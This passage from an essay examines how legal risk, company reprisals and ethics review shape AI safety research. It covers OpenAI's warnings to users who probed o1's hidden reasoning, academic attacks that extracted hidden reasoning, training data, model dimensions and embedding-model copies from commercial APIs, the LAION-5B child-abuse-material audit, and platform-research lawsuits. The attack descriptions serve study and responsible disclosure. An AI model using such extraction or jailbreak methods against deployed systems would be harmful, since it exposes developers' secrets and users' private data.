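In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. Users saw only a filtered version of those steps, written by a second AI model. eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Has Threatened to Ban Users* (2024) describes how hackers and red-teamers tried to uncover the original steps, and how OpenAI responded with warning emails. One user reported getting a warning after merely using the term "reasoning trace". Others confirmed this, including Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at the AI company Scale AI.

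OpenAI said it warned users because they had breached its policies. Landymore's *OpenAI Threatening to Ban Users for Asking Strawberry About Its Reasoning* quotes the warning that further violations "may result in loss of access" to the model. Marco Figueroa of Mozilla received a warning email after a series of jailbreaks and protested publicly that the jailbreaks were for research, according to 80 Level's *OpenAI Threatens People Who Try to Probe New ChatGPT Models*. It is unclear whether Figueroa stopped jailbreaking the model, or whether anyone who received a warning lost access.

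If two words could set off a warning, OpenAI was probably detecting violations automatically, without knowing the user's purpose, which a researcher could explain only after the warning. OpenAI's *Why did I receive a warning about my account* offers an appeal through a link in the warning email. It also advises users to avoid prompts that may produce disallowed content, but someone studying jailbreaks cannot do that and still finish the study.

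Academics who studied hidden reasoning two years later met a different response. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) recovered reasoning that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had hidden, and found passwords and personal details in the hidden parts of logs that other users had published. Five of the eight authors worked at research institutes or a university in Tübingen, Germany, and two at security companies. The team deleted the secrets and, before publication, reported the flaw to the three developers, Microsoft, and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets.

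The developers acknowledged the report, and afterwards the team could no longer carry out the same attacks. The team mentions no suspension, threat or demand to cut the paper in its account of the disclosure. Another researcher, who had reported a related weakness in May 2026, said the companies had not acknowledged any security implications, and apparently met no hostility.

The two episodes are only partly comparable. Panfilov and colleagues contacted the companies after finishing their work, about a problem that affected ordinary customers, whereas the 2024 warnings reached people during their experiments. The German team may also have received automatic warnings but not thought them worth reporting. A team repeating the study today would also have to take into account OpenAI's November 2026 rule on protected reasoning.

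### Training data from ChatGPT

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) measured how much training text an outsider could extract from language models. This matters for privacy because the text may include personal information. ChatGPT seemed at first to reveal almost none of its training text, but the team used a new technique to recover more than ten thousand memorized passages for about $200. To confirm that the passages were memorized, the researchers matched the model's output against nine terabytes of web text.

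Seven of the ten authors worked at Google DeepMind, an OpenAI competitor, and some of the seven also had university posts. The other three were at Cornell, the University of California, Berkeley, and ETH Zurich. In their disclosure statement, they do not mention getting OpenAI's permission in advance or any objection from the company. They found the flaw on July 11, 2023, reported it on August 30, and gave OpenAI the customary 90 days before publishing.

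The findings were therefore published at least 140 days after their discovery. Nasr and colleagues do not attribute the delay to legal caution, and the 90-day period was obviously meant to let OpenAI fix the flaw before others exploited it. In early August, several people had already found the underlying weakness independently, and at least one had posted about it on social media, without realizing that the model was repeating its training data.

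### One secret number and two teams

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024), a study begun with permission, showed that outsiders could recover a model's final layer, which turns its internal calculations into scores for possible next words. They could also learn its hidden dimension, or width, which gives a clue to its total size. Developers often keep such details secret from competitors and attackers.

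Nine of the fourteen authors worked at Google DeepMind, one at OpenAI, and four at ETH Zurich, the University of Washington and McGill University. They tested five OpenAI models because these were the only commercial models they could get advance permission to test. For two older models, they recovered the whole final layer for less than $20. For the other three, they measured only the hidden dimension, to protect the models' weights.

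OpenAI confirmed the measurements, then asked the team not to publish the hidden dimension of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was still in use. The team agreed and deleted all data associated with the attack. It also warned every service it knew to be vulnerable. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The paper appeared at a leading machine-learning conference.

Permission visibly shaped this study. It determined which products the team tested, and the paper states that a number is missing. Few outsiders could expect the same cooperation, judging by the device makers' replies to Gamero-Garrido and colleagues, and few have a co-author at the company they test.

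Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), at the University of Southern California, independently found the same weakness and described it in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs from GPT-3.5 Turbo in February 2024 and estimated that its hidden dimension was at most about 4,600 to 4,650. They guessed that the true figure was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and errors in the data would make the estimate too high. They published that guess in the same month that the other team released its paper without the number.

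Finlayson and colleagues do not describe asking OpenAI for permission. They defend publication by arguing that customers could use the technique to detect unannounced changes to a model, or to check which model a company was really providing. They add that knowing the hidden dimension would not let a competitor copy the model.

The team without industry employers published an estimate that the better-connected team had agreed to withhold. This counts against the idea that academics are always more cautious, although one pair of papers proves little. Researchers who ask a company for permission may have to accept conditions, while those who don't ask can publish what they like but have no promise to rely on if the company objects.

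A third extraction study, *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024), shows how hard it is to identify legal caution from the outside. The researchers built imitations of OpenAI's and Cohere's embedding models, which turn text into numbers for uses such as search. They told both companies more than a month before publishing. To limit misuse, they said, they kept the imitations and training code private but offered other researchers access on request. A university lawyer would have recommended the same restriction, because a public imitation could have competed with the original product, so readers cannot tell whether legal advice played any part.

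None of these papers can rule out later reprisals, because authors finish a paper before the company sees the public reaction to it. A suspension or an angry letter the following month would not appear in the text.

### The record of lawsuits

As of 2024, no AI developer was known to have sued an academic over safety testing. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* reports no known case of a developer going to court against anyone over its terms of use. Longpre and colleagues, who were campaigning for legal protection in March 2024, would surely have mentioned such a lawsuit, but their example of legal danger from an AI company was OpenAI's accusation against *The New York Times*.

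The answer for 2025 and 2026 is less certain. In their July 2026 article on legal risk, Pisaniello and colleagues describe no lawsuit by an AI developer, but they left out identifying details and were not compiling a list of court cases. Lawsuits are the easiest reprisals to discover, since court filings are usually public and the press would be interested. But a company can write to a university, or persuade a researcher to cut a finding, without anyone else hearing of it. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* reports instructions to remove findings, which may have been private in this way.

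The absence of known lawsuits helps a university lawyer less than it might seem. In the earlier example of the image-generator study, the university's decision changed when the chance of a legal threat fell below 1 percent. Suppose that *n* similar studies have gone ahead and none has led to a threat. If the true chance per study is *p*, and the studies are independent, the probability of such a clean record is

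(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 1 percent, that probability falls below 5 percent only when *n* reaches about 300. The lawyer would therefore need roughly 300 comparable studies without a threat to rule out a 1 percent risk with the usual confidence. There may well be that many published jailbreak papers, but the lawyer knows only that few or none led to a public lawsuit, and doesn't know how many led to a private letter. Researchers may also have dropped the riskiest studies beforehand, in which case the completed studies would understate the risk.

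### The evidence from published jailbreaks

The amount of jailbreak research that academics publish is the strongest evidence against a severe chilling effect, because so much work would be hard to explain if fear of legal action were stopping most of it. Longpre and colleagues themselves cite about 20 papers, most of them from 2023, in which outside researchers tested released models. The papers cover requests in less common languages, attempts to persuade a model to misbehave, flaws in image generators, and ways to remove safeguards through a company's own customization tools. The researchers published under their own names, even though several companies' terms prohibited the work.

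The researchers may not have felt safe when they published. At least six people who wrote papers on that list also co-wrote Longpre and colleagues' appeal for legal protection. They may have judged the risk worth taking for their own studies but still wanted it removed. Some may be among the unnamed researchers whose suspensions the appeal mentions. Other academics may have published without weighing the risk, a habit that Xiao and colleagues consider common.

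A large number of jailbreak papers can also hide a loss of other research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that academics would do 100 studies a year if there were no legal risk: 80 text jailbreaks and 20 tests that a company is more likely to resent, such as searches for copied images. If caution stops 5 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second, academics will complete 76 text jailbreaks but only 8 of the other tests. The total falls by 16 percent, and someone who counts only jailbreak papers will see almost no effect.

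The known disputes suggest which studies might be missing. Midjourney's suspensions and OpenAI's accusation against the newspaper both followed tests that exposed the companies to copyright claims. The o1 warnings and the request to withhold a number both protected information that competitors might want. An ordinary jailbreak paper threatens neither interest directly, and it can help the developer improve its safeguards. Researchers who followed these disputes might reasonably conclude that they take less risk by asking a chatbot for dangerous instructions than by asking an image generator for film stills.

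This pattern rests on four episodes, and the sample may be skewed because copyright disputes attract more press coverage than a suspended laboratory account. The pattern could also arise with little fear of the law. Text jailbreaks are cheap to test, easy to score and popular with conferences, so academics might favor them even if companies welcomed every kind of study. Penney's theory of conformity would predict a similar concentration, because research teams can take reassurance from published jailbreaks but not from a kind of test that nobody has tried.

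It is also unclear why the named targets were not academics. Companies may hesitate to act against universities, whose researchers they hire and whose findings they use. If so, academics have less to fear than Southen did, and cautious university lawyers are overestimating the danger. Alternatively, academics may have avoided the tests that provoke companies, leaving that testing to an artist and a newspaper with their own reasons to continue. A list of published papers cannot distinguish these explanations, but a history of the proposals that laboratories considered and rejected could help.

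## Cases from data audits and platform studies

A privacy regulator, a prosecutor or a photographer whose work the researcher has copied may object to a data audit. Closing the researcher's account seldom stops the audit, because the files may be ones that anyone can download.

Copyright is the most ordinary problem. Someone who downloads a million pictures to look for bias copies every one of them, and most are under copyright. In the United States the researcher would rely on fair use, which courts judge case by case. Germany has an exception for scientific research, and in September 2024 a Hamburg court applied it to LAION, a German non-profit that compiles image datasets, after a photographer sued. European privacy law also protects people who appear in the data, even if the pictures are public. Scraping (collecting web pages automatically) often breaches a website's terms. For leaked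 or stolen datasets, *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* cites an earlier review that adds computer misuse and national security to these concerns.

Images of child sexual abuse carry the most serious risk. Knowingly possessing them is a federal crime in the United States, with no exception for research. The law offers a narrow defense to someone who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police. A team that accidentally downloaded such images among billions of others could say it did not know it had them, but it loses that excuse if it audits the data to find them.

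### The audit of LAION-5B

In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), David Thiel looked for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in LAION-5B, a dataset that developers had used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Thiel was then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university center that studied the misuse of online platforms. LAION-5B has more than 5.8 billion entries, each with a caption, some technical information and a link to a picture on the web. Anyone who wants the pictures has to download them separately.

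People who worked with the dataset had long suspected a problem. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) quotes a LAION engineer who wrote in 2021 that the group had tried to remove such links but could not guarantee that it had found them all. Thiel told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that the evidence had remained anecdotal, particularly because people could not legally search for abuse images and had to report any they found. If Thiel is right, the law helped cause a delay of about two years in a basic safety check on one of the most widely used datasets in AI.

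The Observatory's solution was to let other organizations handle the pictures. It began with the entries that LAION's own software had rated most likely to be explicit and sent their links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares a picture's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. Microsoft's computers fetched the pictures so that Stanford's did not have to. The Observatory sent the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may lawfully view such material, to check. It then used information already in the dataset to find related entries and had those checked in the same way.

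Fingerprints can only identify pictures that someone has already reported. To look for new ones, the Observatory ran pictures that PhotoDNA had not flagged through a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety non-profit. It did this in a temporary cloud environment and sent the Canadian center links to the highest-scoring pictures. This step came closest to handling illegal material. According to the Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers viewed no abuse content and reported the matches to both the US clearinghouse for such images and the Canadian center.

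Thiel explained the design to Hendrix in terms of what the law allows. Thiel had worked on child safety at Facebook and may not have needed a university lawyer to point this out. The Observatory was already using PhotoDNA to screen all the social media content it collected. A laboratory without access to PhotoDNA, or without contacts in Canada, would have found the same study much harder to arrange.

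### What the audit found and could not check

The audit flagged 3,226 entries as suspected abuse images, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them. Thiel concluded that anyone who had downloaded the full set of pictures, even in late 2023, possessed thousands of illegal images. That would include university laboratories that had used the dataset for unrelated research. Thiel told Hendrix that nobody was sure how the law applied to them, because lawmakers had more deliberate conduct in mind.

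The work took about three months, and its reliance on outside services limited its coverage. PhotoDNA accepted about five requests a second by default. At that rate, checking every entry in LAION-5B would have taken about 37 years, so the Observatory had to concentrate on the entries most likely to be illegal. It could easily have missed illegal images that LAION's software had rated as harmless.

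About 30 percent of the links the Observatory checked no longer worked. If the dead links had led to illegal pictures as often as the live ones, the original number would have been about 43 percent higher than the number found. Thiel expected websites to remove abuse images faster than other pictures, which would make the shortfall larger, and guessed that the true figure was two to five times the number found. The audit also could not establish how much these pictures had helped image generators produce similar ones, since a model can combine things it has learned separately.

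LAION disputes the higher estimates. *Releasing Re-LAION-5B* (LAION, 2024) describes comparing the dataset with about 16 million fingerprints of known images and links from child-protection groups, and with others from Thiel. LAION found 2,236 matches, including the 1,008 that the audit had confirmed, and called this an upper limit because many of the links were probably dead. The limit applies only to material those groups already knew about, because LAION could not look at the images either and so could not count illegal ones that nobody had reported.

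LAION withdrew the dataset on December 19, 2023, the day before Stanford published the report. After speaking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, LAION added to its notice, *Safety Review for LAION 5B* (2023), that European privacy law required the immediate deletion of such data. It later urged everyone with a copy to delete it or remove the suspect links.

Publishing a corrected version was difficult because anyone could compare it with the old dataset, identify the removed links, and so obtain a list of abuse images. Thiel did not know whether publishing such a list would be legal. LAION addressed this by also removing tens of millions of other entries, which hid the illegal links among harmless ones. It released the cleaned dataset in August 2024, about eight months after the withdrawal, and required users to state their affiliation and agree to conditions before downloading it.

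LAION also complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. Security researchers normally warn the affected organization first, as the teams that extracted data from ChatGPT did. Legal risk does not fully explain the lack of warning, because Thiel gave LAION fingerprints instead of links in 2024 and could presumably have done so earlier.

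The Observatory could study LAION-5B only because LAION had published it. Thiel suspected that other image generators had similar problems to varying degrees, but their developers kept the training data secret. A developer's lawyers have a reason to advise against publishing training data, since outsiders could then audit it and may find that the company possesses illegal material.

### Researchers who outsourced or avoided the work

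Other academics have adapted to the same laws in different ways. 404 Media spoke to Bryce Westlake, a forensic scientist who sends some data checking and cleaning to colleagues in Canada, where the law makes exceptions for research. Marcus Rogers and Kathryn Seigfried-Spellar at Purdue University have law-enforcement status, which lets them examine abuse images in a guarded police facility. Few computer scientists could get such an arrangement, and those who did would still have to work in a police facility instead of an ordinary laboratory.

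Even with this status, Seigfried-Spellar decided not to scrape pictures from adult forums on Reddit because she could not verify that everyone pictured was over 18. The pictures would have trained her software for a study of whether investigators could identify people by their hands. Most of them were probably lawful, so this is a clear example of legal caution shaping a dataset. But it was also an ethical decision, and many researchers would have made it without any threat of prosecution.

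### Testing image models for illegal output

The problem is worse for researchers testing whether an image generator can produce child abuse images. To test a safeguard, they have to request something it should block. If the safeguard fails, they may have created an illegal image, so a test that finds a flaw carries more legal risk than one that finds none.

Pfefferkorn (2024), in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*, concluded that the US Constitution's free speech protection covers some AI-generated child sexual abuse material, but not material such as faked pornographic images of real teenagers. A tester cannot be sure beforehand which kind a model will produce. In October 2026 a federal appeals court ruled in *United States v. Anderegg* that a person may privately possess AI-generated images at home if they show no real person and never leave the house. Gullon-Scott (2026), in *Why A US Ruling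 On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*, calls the ruling narrow by design. The ruling would be little help to a university laboratory, which is not a home and would normally need to share its results with the developer.

The uncertainty prevents some research. Thorn, which supplied the classifier for the Stanford audit, has to wait for feedback from partners who are legally allowed to store and review abuse images. Thorn engineer David Rust-Smith told Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, that Thorn would do more red teaming if it could, but held back "because there's so much uncertainty around which parts of this are risky". Thorn is not a university, but this is a firsthand account of AI safety work from an organization with unusual expertise in the subject.

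A chilling effect, in the usual sense, deters lawful research. Thorn's caution about work that might be lawful fits that description, and clearer guidance could help. But some of the missing tests would be crimes under the law as written, and only a change in the law or an official promise not to prosecute could solve that problem.

The risk also extends to people who release models. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) warns that researchers, as well as companies, can face legal risk over what users make with a generative model they provide. An academic might therefore have a legal reason to withhold a model even if the study itself was legal.

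Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, wants Congress to pass a narrow legal safe harbor for this kind of testing. She told Mithani that the Justice Department could instead publish a letter promising not to prosecute, similar to its 2022 policy on hacking, or the president could issue an executive order, but a later administration could withdraw either one. Companies could also negotiate private agreements with the department, but this would not work on a large scale. Arkansas already exempts adversarial testing from its possession law, but the exemption does not protect against federal charges.

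The main objection to a safe harbor is that offenders might pose as safety testers. Pfefferkorn suggests reducing this risk by protecting only a company's employees and contractors. That would exclude most academics unless they signed a contract with the company they wanted to test, and the company would probably want some control over what they published. The safe harbor could instead cover approved institutions, but someone would have to approve them and inspect their work.

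Pfefferkorn has also met resistance in Congress from people who see a safe harbor as a favor to large technology companies. In January 2026, after people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualized images of real people, she renewed her appeal in *The New York Times*. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* quotes her argument that current laws do not properly distinguish well-intentioned testers from malicious users, and that this frightens companies away from testing.

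### Britain's defense for authorized testers

Britain has gone further than the United States by giving ministers the power to create a defense for testers. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025), a Home Office minister acknowledged that existing law either blocked companies from testing for illegal sexual images or exposed them to significant legal risk. The proposed defense would apply throughout the United Kingdom and cover tests for child abuse material, extreme pornography, intimate images made without consent, and other help a model might give abusers, such as advice on grooming.

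The defense became part of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, but it covers only testers whom ministers have authorized, and ministers must make regulations before they can authorize anyone. A British academic without this authorization could not rely on the defense. According to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), the minister told the House of Lords that the regulations would need Parliament's approval and that testers would have to meet strict conditions. In May 2026, the government's factsheet on child abuse material, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), still described the defense as a power for ministers to use.

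It is also unclear how many academics will qualify. In *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, the government promised new protections for AI researchers, but its examples of authorized testers were AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation. A university could argue that it is equally suitable. If it were authorized, its lawyers could rely on that authorization instead of the researcher's good intentions, which should make approval easier.

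Authorization matters all the more because the Act creates a new offense of possessing, adapting or supplying an AI model optimized to make child abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. The factsheet says the offense is aimed at offenders and will not criminalize ordinary developers. But a researcher who obtained one of these models to learn how to detect its output would possess what the offense describes.

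### The winding down of the Stanford Internet Observatory

The Observatory's troubles came from its research on elections and vaccines, not from the LAION-5B audit. In 2020 it joined other research groups in tracking false claims about the US election and reporting some of them to platforms. Republicans in Congress accused it of helping the government censor lawful speech. In 2023 the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Stanford for documents, and activists sued the university and some of its researchers, claiming they had conspired with officials to suppress conservative views.

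Alex Stamos, the Observatory's founder, stepped down as director in November 2023. In June 2024, news outlets reported that Stanford was winding the center down, had not renewed the contract of its research manager, Renée DiResta, and had told other staff to look for jobs elsewhere. Stanford had reportedly spent millions of dollars on legal costs.

Stanford denied that it had dismantled the Observatory because of outside pressure. It said that the center's founding grants were running out and that work on child safety would continue under new leadership. It also condemned the lawsuits and congressional investigations for chilling academic research. Supporters of the Observatory saw a university retreating under political attack, while Republican critics welcomed the news as a victory for free speech. The financial and political explanations partly overlap, since a center facing lawsuits and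 subpoenas may find it harder to raise money.

That month the Supreme Court rejected a related case, *Murthy v. Missouri*, because the plaintiffs could not show that they had standing to sue. The Court did not decide whether officials had unlawfully pressured platforms. Stanford had paid its lawyers by then, so a favorable ruling could not undo the cost.

The case suggests that *C*, the cost of a legal threat, can fall on projects that nobody objected to. A university lawyer who considers only the likely dispute over a data audit will miss the risk that opponents of one project will burden an entire center. But Stanford kept the child-safety work, which had support from both parties, so a political attack on one subject does not necessarily end research on another.

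### Platform studies and the courts

Three disputes over online platforms show what an AI auditor might expect from a court, and what can happen when no court is involved. The first is *Sandvig v. Barr* (earlier *Sandvig v. Sessions*), the suit over fake profiles on employment websites. In March 2020, the judge found that the planned audit would not be a crime under the CFAA, and dismissed the case because the academics no longer faced the danger they had sued over.

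The judge did not need to decide whether the Constitution protects this kind of research, as the academics had argued, and left that question open. The decision also did not prevent a website from suing for breach of contract, and it did not bind other courts. An AI researcher could cite it to reassure a lawyer who feared prosecution, but it would not help much against a letter from a company threatening to sue.

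Researchers at New York University's Ad Observatory, led by Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the political advertisements Facebook showed them. Facebook demanded in October 2020 that the researchers stop, and disabled their accounts in August 2021, but the dispute never went to court. Facebook said that the extension collected information about people who had not agreed to take part. The researchers replied that those people were advertisers, whose names Facebook already made public.

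Facebook also cited its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. A Commission official publicly responded that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Facebook did not restore the accounts. Edelson said the suspension also cut off more than two dozen other researchers and journalists who got data through the project. No court considered whether Facebook was right about privacy.

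An AI auditor could easily face the same argument. Suppose a team asks volunteers to donate their chatbot conversations so it can learn how often the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. The conversations may mention relatives or colleagues who never agreed to take part. The developer could cite these people's privacy as its reason for closing the team's accounts, and university counsel might find this harder to dismiss than a complaint about bad publicity.

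In July 2023 X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had scraped posts and published reports about hate speech on the platform. X claimed breach of contract and unlawful access to data, and sought tens of millions of dollars for advertising revenue it said it had lost because of the reports. In March 2024 Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case, writing that X was trying to punish the group for its speech. A California law against suits of this kind helped the group end the case early.

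The ruling did not give researchers a right to scrape. Much of Breyer's reasoning concerned the damages X sought, which came from the reports' effect on advertisers rather than from harm to its computers. A company that could show scraping had slowed its service would have a stronger case. X appealed to the Ninth Circuit, whose decisions, unlike Breyer's, bind federal courts in California and eight other western states.

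A scraper can also be liable for breach of contract even if it has not broken hacking law. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit found that hiQ Labs probably did not breach the federal hacking law by collecting public profiles from LinkedIn, but later that year a lower court held that the company had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. A court might be more sympathetic to a university, since hiQ was a business with no academic purpose, but the university would still have to pay to defend itself.

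### Permission, data agreements and delay

Companies can also put pressure on their critics without suing them. Marwick, Kaufman and colleagues describe in *Risky Research*, a guide from the Association of Internet Researchers, how Meta used its lawyers to challenge the credibility of researchers at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro who had exposed flaws in its moderation of advertisements. They also warn that university committees may dismiss methods that breach a platform's terms, such as scraping, which can end a project before the company hears of it.

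The guide advises researchers to ask whether their findings will embarrass a company that often sues, and how their university has treated colleagues in similar trouble. It also recommends that they consider their career stage, because a doctoral student or someone on a short contract has less protection if a dispute halts the work. The advice is about internet research in general, but it applies equally to an AI laboratory that scrapes a platform to build or check a dataset.

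A formal agreement with the company removes the dispute over permission but can take years. In April 2018, Facebook and a group of academics announced Social Science One, a partnership to study the platform's effect on elections. Universities had to sign data agreements, and Facebook spent a long time working out how to share information without identifying users or breaking privacy law. It did not release the main dataset until February 2020. A delay of nearly two years could rule out the project for a doctoral student with three or four years of funding.

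The agreement also left the academics reliant on Facebook to describe its data accurately. In 2021 the company admitted that it had accidentally left about half of its American users out of the dataset, which cast doubt on studies that had used it. An outside scrape might have exposed the error sooner, but it would have required the kind of access Facebook had just denied the researchers in New York.

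## How ethics review affects AI safety studies

Ethics committees can delay or change the AI safety studies they review, sometimes for legal reasons. Their approval gives researchers little protection if someone later complains.

### When a test of a machine involves people

American IRBs apply federal regulations known as the Common Rule. Government-funded research on human subjects must have IRB approval, and universities generally require it for other human-subjects research too (Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez et al., 2025, *Ethics in Computer Security Research*). The Common Rule defines a human subject as a living individual about whom a researcher obtains information through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. A study that only counts a chatbot's refusals has no human subjects, but some other AI safety studies do.

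| Study | Human subjects? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking a chatbot | Usually no | The results concern a model |
| Auditing a public dataset | Usually no | The information is not private |
| Testing whether AI arguments change volunteers' opinions | Yes | The team interacts with people and records their views |
| Reading private chatbot logs that include names | Yes | The logs contain identifiable private information |
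| Paying people to attack a model | It depends | The team may be studying the model, the people or both |
| Posting AI comments on a forum to see who is persuaded | Yes | The team intervenes in people's discussions and records their reactions |

Paid red teamers are a difficult case because they count as human subjects only if the study collects information about them. A team that records only which prompts worked can argue that the information is about the model and that the red teamers are workers. They become human subjects if the team also measures how violent output affects their mood.

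The Common Rule allows lighter review of some harmless experiments, but participants who will be misled must agree to that beforehand. To deceive people who don't know they are in a study, researchers need the IRB to waive consent. It can do so only if, among other conditions, the risk is minimal and the study couldn't practicably be done without the waiver.

Under the rule, IRBs also should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings. An IRB may ask whether a jailbreak study will distress its red teamers, but should not reject the study because criminals might copy the published prompts. IRBs consider legal risk mainly when it falls on participants rather than researchers. If volunteers attack a chatbot through their own accounts, the IRB can ask the team to warn them that they may lose those accounts. In *Encountering Your IRB 2.0*, Yanow and Schwartz-Shea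 observe that IRBs focus largely on complying with the details of government policy, and they urge scholars to discuss research ethics more broadly among themselves.

### Committees in Europe and Britain

Outside the United States, requirements for ethics review vary more. Sri Ramulu and colleagues note that researchers may be free to decide whether to seek review, or may need it for certain funding. Applicants to Horizon Europe, the European Union's main research fund, must answer ethics questions about any AI in their project, even if it has no human participants. Some European researchers have no ethics committee to review their work.

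Data protection law complicates review for anyone who studies user logs. *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (2025), which discusses research into algorithmic agents, points out that the law requires researchers to restrict how they share personal data, while research ethics often encourages them to share data openly. It adds that a method may seem intrusive in legal research but be standard practice to a social science or medical board. A team that collects donated chatbot conversations could therefore get different decisions from two committees at the same university.

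British guidance brings legal risk into ethics review more explicitly than the Common Rule does. The UK Research Integrity Office's *The impact of changing legislation on good research practice* treats legal risks to researchers and their institutions as an ethics issue. A British committee that follows this guidance has a reason to ask whether a jailbreak study could lead to a claim against the university, but it may not have a member who can answer.

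### Mistaking approval for legal advice

Ethical and legal judgments of a study can differ in either direction. *When Ethics and Legal Rules Collide* (2026), an article about breaking terms of service to collect data, describes ethics as moral principles and law as formal rules that institutions enforce. An AI audit that uses fake accounts may breach a contract without hurting anyone, while an experiment that manipulates lonely users may be wrong even if no law forbids it.

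Xiao and colleagues observed that some academics assume the IRB also handles legal risk, and they recommend treating law and ethics as separate inquiries. In the 2025 interviews for *Navigating the Ethics of Internet Measurement*, one researcher confused the two, feeling safe after following the Menlo Report, a 2012 guide to ethics in computing research: "I was doing everything legally, right?" Another participant said that law and ethics tended to be different. All 16 participants came from one research group, so the study cannot show how common the confusion is.

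A third member of that group accidentally scanned a server that police were monitoring. Questions about the scan reached other parts of the university, but the researcher had told the institute about the project in advance, and prompt explanations calmed the dispute. Telling the institute early probably helped more than ethics approval would have.

The textbook *Bit by Bit*, in its section "Respect for Law and Public Interest", recommends outside ethical review partly as a way to get advice about legal requirements. A committee can give this advice if a member knows the relevant law. But an IRB's finding that a jailbreak study has no human subjects has no bearing on whether the student running it breached a company's terms.

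### Committees that worry about lawsuits

Some committees do consider legal risk, but mainly the university's. For *Principle versus practice*, Vaughan (2023) interviewed 21 mostly early-career researchers who study the far right or misogynist online communities. Many believed that their committees cared more about liability than about harm. They reported concern over data protection law, anti-terrorism law and websites' terms. Two committees made researchers consult lawyers about methods such as scraping. One doctoral student was comfortable with the ethics of a project but not with its legality, and was not allowed to consult the university's legal team because students were not employees.

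This attention to liability can make review less informative. According to *Principle versus practice*, some researchers chose wording that would not alarm the committee, and three promised precautions, particularly on mental health support, that they did not follow. The rules were also inconsistent, as some researchers needed approval because they were studying the internet, while others were excused for the same reason. Three researchers described constructive reviews, though they first had to teach the committee about their subject.

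These are applicants' accounts, and a committee might have described the same decisions as protecting people. Vaughan also found some participants through people who suggested colleagues with known experiences of harm or an interest in researcher safety, so bad experiences may be more common in the sample than in the field as a whole.

The findings apply best to AI data audits, which often use the same scraping methods and break the same kinds of terms of service. They are less relevant to ordinary jailbreak studies, many of which never go to an ethics committee. Words such as "attack" might alarm a committee reviewing AI research, much as "extremism" did in Vaughan's study. But research on the far right also exposes people to harassment and terrorist material, so a committee has more reason to be cautious about it than about most AI tests.

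### What security papers say about ethics and law

Few published security papers discuss the law. Sri Ramulu and colleagues read all 1,154 papers from the four leading computer security conferences of 2024 and recorded what each said about ethics.

| What the paper contained | Papers | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|
| No discussion of ethics | 839 | 73% |
| Some discussion of ethics | 315 | 27% |
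| A separate ethics section | 270 | 23% |
| A mention of complying with laws | 56 | 5% |

Most of the 839 papers presented proofs, system designs or other work that didn't involve human participants or specific security flaws, so they may have had little to discuss. The 56 papers that mentioned legal compliance often referred to data protection law, not hacking law or contracts. The other authors may still have considered legal risk. A lawyer might well advise leaving the subject out, since a paragraph about breaching a contract's terms would be a written admission.

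The IRB's remit also shapes what authors report. Of the 116 papers involving human subjects, 99 mentioned a review board, compared with 52 of the other 1,038. The counts cover computer security as a whole, but the same pattern seems likely in AI safety, where few studies involve human participants.

Sri Ramulu and colleagues also interviewed 24 researchers, several of whom had dropped ideas because they could find no ethical way to carry them out. One had studied companies' questionable marketing claims and decided not to publish such findings, even though they were true, because it might be unethical to damage the businesses. University counsel might also have advised against publishing, for fear of a defamation claim. Anyone who surveyed researchers about abandoned projects without asking why they were abandoned could easily mistake this case for a legal chilling effect.

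### The University of Minnesota's Linux experiment

In 2020 Qiushi Wu, a doctoral student at the University of Minnesota, and Wu's supervisor, Kangjie Lu, tested whether someone could slip security flaws into Linux, an open-source operating system, by disguising them as minor repairs. They emailed a few such changes under false names to the developers who maintain the code, without telling them it was an experiment. If a developer approved a change, Wu and Lu planned to reveal the flaw and supply a correct version before the change went any further.

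Sri Ramulu and colleagues recount that peer reviewers advised the team to contact its IRB, which decided that the work was not human-subjects research. The team said it was studying the process for checking code, not the people who checked it. But it got its results by deceiving particular people and studying their replies, so another IRB might reasonably have disagreed. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the four leading security conferences, accepted the paper.

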